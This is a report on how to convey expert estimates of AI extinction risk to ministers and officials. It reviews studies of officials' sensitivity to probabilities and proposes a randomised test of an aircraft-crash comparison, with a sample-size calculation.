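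Bands suit estimates that nobody knows to within a factor of two. The UK National Risk Register, the public version of the government's risk assessment, uses a similar system. Its 2023 edition has five likelihood bands, with boundaries at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%, and most of them cover a five-year period. Converting AI estimates to that period, on the assumption of constant risk, changes the picture:

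| Estimate | Over five years | Register band |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.02% | Below 0.2% |
| Specialists: 3% by 2100 | Just under 0.2% | Below 0.2% |
| Hubinger: over 10% in ten years | Over 5% | 5–25% |

The tournament's specialists and superforecasters disagree, but both of their estimates fall in the register's lowest likelihood band. The specialists' estimate would fall in a higher band if they expected slightly more of the risk to come early. The register's impact scale has a similar limit, because its highest level starts at just over 1,000 deaths. A minister could see from the register that Hubinger's estimate is far higher than the other two, but not that the other two differ or that the event is extinction.

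Sorting the estimates for the original period into power-of-ten bands separates the two groups. The bands are still too coarse to show the effect of a safety measure, since the Delphi experts' 21.5% and 12% would share a band on either scale. For a first briefing on the disagreement, three sentences can give the two medians and their spread: "In 2022, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and half of them answered between 0.25% and 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and three quarters said 1% or less. These are judgements, and there are no past cases to check them against."

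## Testing a comparison on officials before using it

Most of the experiments described so far used students, patients or online volunteers, who may interpret numbers differently from ministers and senior officials. A few studies have tested officials directly. These were not about AI catastrophe, but they show how strongly officials respond to numbers and how a ministry could test its own comparison.

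### How officials respond to numbers

In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) tested 191 employees of 22 US federal agencies who work with evidence about government programmes. Each official read descriptions of six hypothetical programmes and chose the highest cost at which each would be worth funding, from under $1,000 to $1 billion. The researchers randomly varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether the reported outcome was a final one, such as better health, or an intermediate one, such as clicks on an advertisement. Together these gave the programme's impact in person-years, which differed by a factor of up to 1,000 between versions.

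The officials valued a programme with ten times the impact only about twice as highly (an elasticity of 0.33). Their valuations responded even less to the number of people reached, with an elasticity of 0.24. Officials therefore show the same scope insensitivity that researchers have found in students.

Two aids helped the officials. One showed two versions of a programme side by side on a page, and the other was a calculator that converted each possible cost into an annual cost per person helped, using figures the officials already had. The researchers repeated the experiment with 500 members of the public. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* gives the results for each aid. The table shows how much more each group would pay for a programme with ten times the impact.

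| | Officials | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **No aid** | 2.1 times as much | 1.6 times |
| **Calculator** | 3.4 times | 2.4 times |
| **Side by side** | 3.9 times | 2.9 times |
| **Both aids** | Not tested | 4.0 times |

Both aids worked mainly by lowering what officials would pay for weak programmes. The benefit disappeared when officials went back to judging programmes without an aid, so a briefer who finds a helpful layout should use it every time. Officials also varied widely in their sensitivity to impact. The most sensitive quarter raised their valuations almost in proportion to impact, while the least sensitive quarter valued programmes about equally even when one had 1,000 times the impact of another. Only 13% of the officials invited took part, and many were recruited through their agencies' evidence staff, so officials in general may be less sensitive to impact than this group.

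*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) studied how people revise an estimate. The 400 respondents came mostly from workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Of these, 21% were policymakers and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies. Respondents gave probabilities for the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, read the results of two studies, and gave their probabilities again. They changed their estimates more when the results were better than they expected than when the results were worse. They also seemed to pay too little attention to confidence intervals, though only some of the tests for this were statistically significant. Policymakers were no more biased than researchers, but at the start they were more certain and knew less about the evidence.

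In further experiments, people took more account of a study's precision when they saw its sample size instead of a confidence interval. A briefer can't use sample size to convey the uncertainty about extinction from AI, because that uncertainty doesn't come from a sample. An official who reads that half of specialists answered between 0.25% and 12% may therefore treat the 3% median as more certain than it is.

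Some officials worry that putting numbers on judgements makes the judgements look scientific and encourages rash decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* with 407 national security officials at two American military colleges. The officials read invented proposals, such as a hostage rescue, with the probabilities given either in words ("likely") or in numbers (65%). They then rated, from 1 to 7, their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information.

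At one college, 199 officials read a single version of the hostage rescue. Giving the chances as numbers instead of words lowered their average support for acting from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised their support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. At a second college, 208 officials read about a rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces, and numbers made no significant difference to their support for acting overall. But numbers did lower support by 0.92 points among the officials there who read the same version of the rescue, so the caution may be specific to that scenario. One possible explanation is that officials took "likely" to mean a better chance than 65%.

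The officials at the second college did respond to the size of the probabilities, generally supporting proposals with favourable odds and opposing those with poor ones. But in the rescue, for example, the chance that the hostages were at the suspected site was 50%, 65% or 80%. Officials may find it much harder to tell 0.3% from 3%, as people comparing chemical plants did.

### Can the public stand in for officials?

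Officials are hard to recruit, and some evidence supports testing a comparison on the public instead. Cochrane found no difference in how health professionals and consumers responded to formats, and Friedman and colleagues found that officials and online volunteers reacted similarly to numbers. Toma and Bell's aids helped both officials and the public.

A study of climate policymakers points the other way. In *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues asked 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris conference how likely various temperature rises were by 2100, then showed them climate models' forecasts for a particular path of emissions and asked again. Some policymakers saw only the average and range of the forecasts, some also saw the outliers, and some saw every model's forecast as a dot. Those who saw every forecast tended to give probabilities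 closer to the models'. The format made no significant difference to 140 MBA students, although a similar effect would have been harder to detect in this smaller group.

Format also mattered to psychologists in forensic facilities but not to their colleagues elsewhere, so even people in the same profession can respond differently. A test on the public is an inexpensive way to reject a bad comparison, but it is weaker evidence that a comparison will work on a minister. The Paris study also suggests a chart worth testing for AI, with one dot for each forecaster's estimate.

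### What has been tried with AI

No published randomised experiment appears to have tested comparisons for AI catastrophe on officials, but such comparisons are already used in political debate. In September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders was convening senators for a briefing on AI's dangers, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe.

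The closest experiment to testing a comparison on officials measured their interest in AI policy. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes sending one of six emails at random to each of about 7,300 US state legislators in late 2021. Stories, such as one about a man police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, raised engagement by 30% compared with basic information about the sender. Expert information did about as well. Engagement meant opening a fact sheet or story, or signing up for or attending a webinar, none of which requires understanding a probability.

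Campaigners have also briefed politicians without a control group. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes the campaign group ControlAI's meetings with British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an outside evaluation, mentions an amendment on AI emergencies that 11 MPs co-sponsored, including two ControlAI signatories. The briefings may have contributed to that support, but the support is not evidence that the MPs could restate an estimate or its conditions.

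### A change of belief at Harvard

A survey at a public event shows why belief and understanding need separate questions. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes. He then had a 35-minute discussion with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

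Attendees chose one of seven ranges to estimate the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. The mean rose by only 6 percentage points, and 61% of attendees did not change their answer.

| Earlier familiarity with the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
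|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their answers most. Of the ten self-described experts, two gave lower answers after the talk and none gave higher ones. The experts may have heard the arguments before or found them weak, but with only two changes, the drop could easily be chance. There was no control group, and people who chose to attend a talk on this subject are not typical of the public or of officials.

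The survey told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, but it didn't check what they had understood. Someone whose answer rose from 50% to 70% may have followed a new argument, or may have trusted the speaker and forgotten that assumption. Someone who stayed at 50% may have understood everything. The survey could have distinguished these people by asking whether their answer would still apply if governments imposed strict rules.

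Attendees' average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase among newcomers. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign of greater clarity. But confidence is a poor guide to knowledge, even among people whose work depends on judging uncertainty. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by 1,894 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partner countries. Statements they considered 90% likely to be true were true only 58% of the time. Two minutes of training made the officials significantly less overconfident.

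### A test with four groups

A ministry or research institute could test a comparison by writing one briefing paragraph with and without it, and giving each version at two probabilities ten times apart. Each official reads one of the four texts, chosen at random. Every text begins the same way, apart from the probability:

> For this exercise, suppose a panel of forecasters estimates that, if current policies continue, there is a 3 in 1,000 chance that AI causes human extinction by 2050. This estimate is based on the panel's judgement, not on a count of past cases.

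The last sentence depends on the version:

| | Lower probability | Higher probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain number** | "The panel's estimate is 3 in 1,000." | "The panel's estimate is 30 in 1,000." |
| **With a comparison** | "It is like boarding an aircraft with a 3 in 1,000 chance of crashing." | "It is like boarding an aircraft with a 30 in 1,000 chance of crashing." |

The plain version repeats the number because the comparison does, and repetition alone could help people remember it. The word "suppose" is there so that officials don't come away believing an invented forecast. Each official should see only one of the two probabilities. The officials in Toma and Bell's study became more sensitive when they saw two versions side by side, so showing both would make a single-estimate briefing look clearer than it is.

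The officials then answer four questions, in this order and without looking back at the text:

1. **Perceived likelihood:** From 0 to 10, how likely does this event seem?
2. **Decision:** How would you divide $100 million between preventing it and three other programmes?
3. **Restatement:** What chance did the panel give, of what event, by when, and on what condition?
4. **Ranking:** Is the panel's figure higher or lower than the lifetime risk of death by lightning (0.0003%), the lifetime risk of death on the roads (1.3%) and the chance of a coin landing heads (50%)?

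Officials do the ranking last because its familiar risks would otherwise give everyone comparison events, including the groups with the plain number. The road risk, based on the older American rate, falls between the two versions of the estimate, so the right answer is "lower" for half the officials and "higher" for the rest. The familiar risks are given as percentages, so officials have to convert between formats and can't just match numbers.

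Asking officials for a budget measures their decision better than asking whether the risk is acceptable. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, most national security experts already put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. If most officials answer "unacceptable" whichever version they read, a yes-or-no question can't show much difference between the versions.

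It may also help to add a group that reads something much more alarming. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which members of the public read packets of material about AI. The researchers included a "Doomsday" packet to check that one reading session could change people's views at all. If officials' ratings don't change after reading such a text, then finding no effect from the aircraft comparison would be weak evidence that the comparison has no effect.

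### Telling understanding from alarm

The next table gives invented results for the plain number and four possible outcomes for the comparison. "Correct" is the share of officials who answer both the restatement and the ranking questions correctly.

| | Likelihood rating at 3 in 1,000 | Rating at 30 in 1,000 | Prevention budget at each | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain number** | 3.0 | 4.0 | $10m, $14m | 60% |
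| **Comparison helps** | 2.5 | 5.0 | $8m, $22m | 80% |
| **Comparison alarms** | 5.0 | 6.0 | $20m, $24m | 60% |
| **Comparison reassures** | 1.5 | 2.5 | $4m, $8m | 60% |
| **Officials remember the number but stop responding to it** | 6.0 | 6.0 | $24m, $24m | 80% |

When the comparison helps, more officials answer correctly and the gap between the two ratings grows from 1 point to 2.5. When it only alarms or reassures them, both ratings move by the same amount and no more officials answer correctly. In the last row, as in the invented theatre briefing, officials remember the estimate better but don't respond to its size.

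Testing a comparison at only one probability would be misleading. At 30 in 1,000, the helpful and alarming comparisons both raise the rating, to 5.0 and 6.0 respectively. At 3 in 1,000, the helpful comparison lowers the rating, so it could be mistaken for false reassurance.

A uniform rise shows that the comparison has made officials more worried without helping them understand or use the number, though it doesn't prove that they are now too worried. The ministry should decide before the test which results would lead it to adopt the comparison, so that nobody can pick the most convenient measure afterwards. It should also avoid generalising from a single example, because a good result for the aircraft comparison would be little evidence of how well dice or lightning would work. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own experiments, each of which compared personal scenarios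 with only one expert's story.

### How many officials are needed

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists, which they call 80% *power*, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. To compare the averages of two groups, the number of people needed in each is about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²,

where *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to the 80% power. For a difference of 0.4 standard deviations,

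*n* = 2 × 7.84 / 0.16 = 98,

or about 100 officials per group and 400 in all. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, this difference is one point on the 0–10 scale.

An effect of 0.4 is plausible but perhaps optimistic. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that personal scenarios changed how close a risk felt by slightly less than that, compared with an expert's story. Numbers reduced support for the hostage rescue by about 0.47 standard deviations at the college where officials read nothing else. If the true effect is 0.2, the test needs four times as many people.

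Showing that the comparison has widened the gap between the low and high ratings also takes more people. That calculation uses the averages of all four groups, each with its own random error, which doubles the requirement to 196 per group for a change of 0.4 standard deviations. With 100 per group, the test has 80% power only if the gap widens by at least 0.56 standard deviations, or 1.4 points. The helpful comparison in the invented results widened it by 1.5 points, just above that minimum.

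Recruiting 400 officials by invitation is difficult. At Toma and Bell's response rate, it would take about 3,100 invitations. Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states, enough for only one of the four groups. Training courses are a better place to recruit. More than 95% of the officials Friedman and colleagues approached at the two military colleges answered their survey. Friedman's later study surveyed a much larger sample over eight years by making the survey part of the curriculum and giving participants feedback on their own biases. A civil-service college could do the same, as long as it randomly assigns the texts to individuals rather than to whole classes.

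### When only fifteen officials are available

Splitting fifteen officials into groups of seven and eight would waste their time. A test that small has 80% power only for differences of about 1.4 standard deviations, or 3.6 points on the rating scale, so it would miss most effects worth knowing about. Any difference it found would probably be exaggerated.

The fifteen are more useful for finding misunderstandings. Each one reads the paragraph with the comparison and explains it aloud, as if to the minister. The briefer listens for specific mistakes, such as thinking that 3 in 1,000 people will die, dropping "if current policies continue", or assuming that the AI estimate comes from records as crash statistics do. If a fifth of all officials would make a particular mistake, the chance that at least one of the fifteen makes it is

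1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 96%.

Hearing no mistakes is less conclusive, because up to 18% of officials could still misread the paragraph even if all fifteen explain it correctly. Interviewing five people at a time and rewriting the paragraph after each round is sensible, since a mistake that a third of officials would make has an 87% chance of turning up among five.

Interviews can't show whether the comparison makes officials more alarmed or less sensitive to probability. The briefer can check this by running the four-group test on junior civil servants or the public and treating the result as provisional. If the comparison raises both ratings equally in that larger group, the briefer should drop it, even if all fifteen officials say they like it. If there is no time for a larger test, the plain number is safer.
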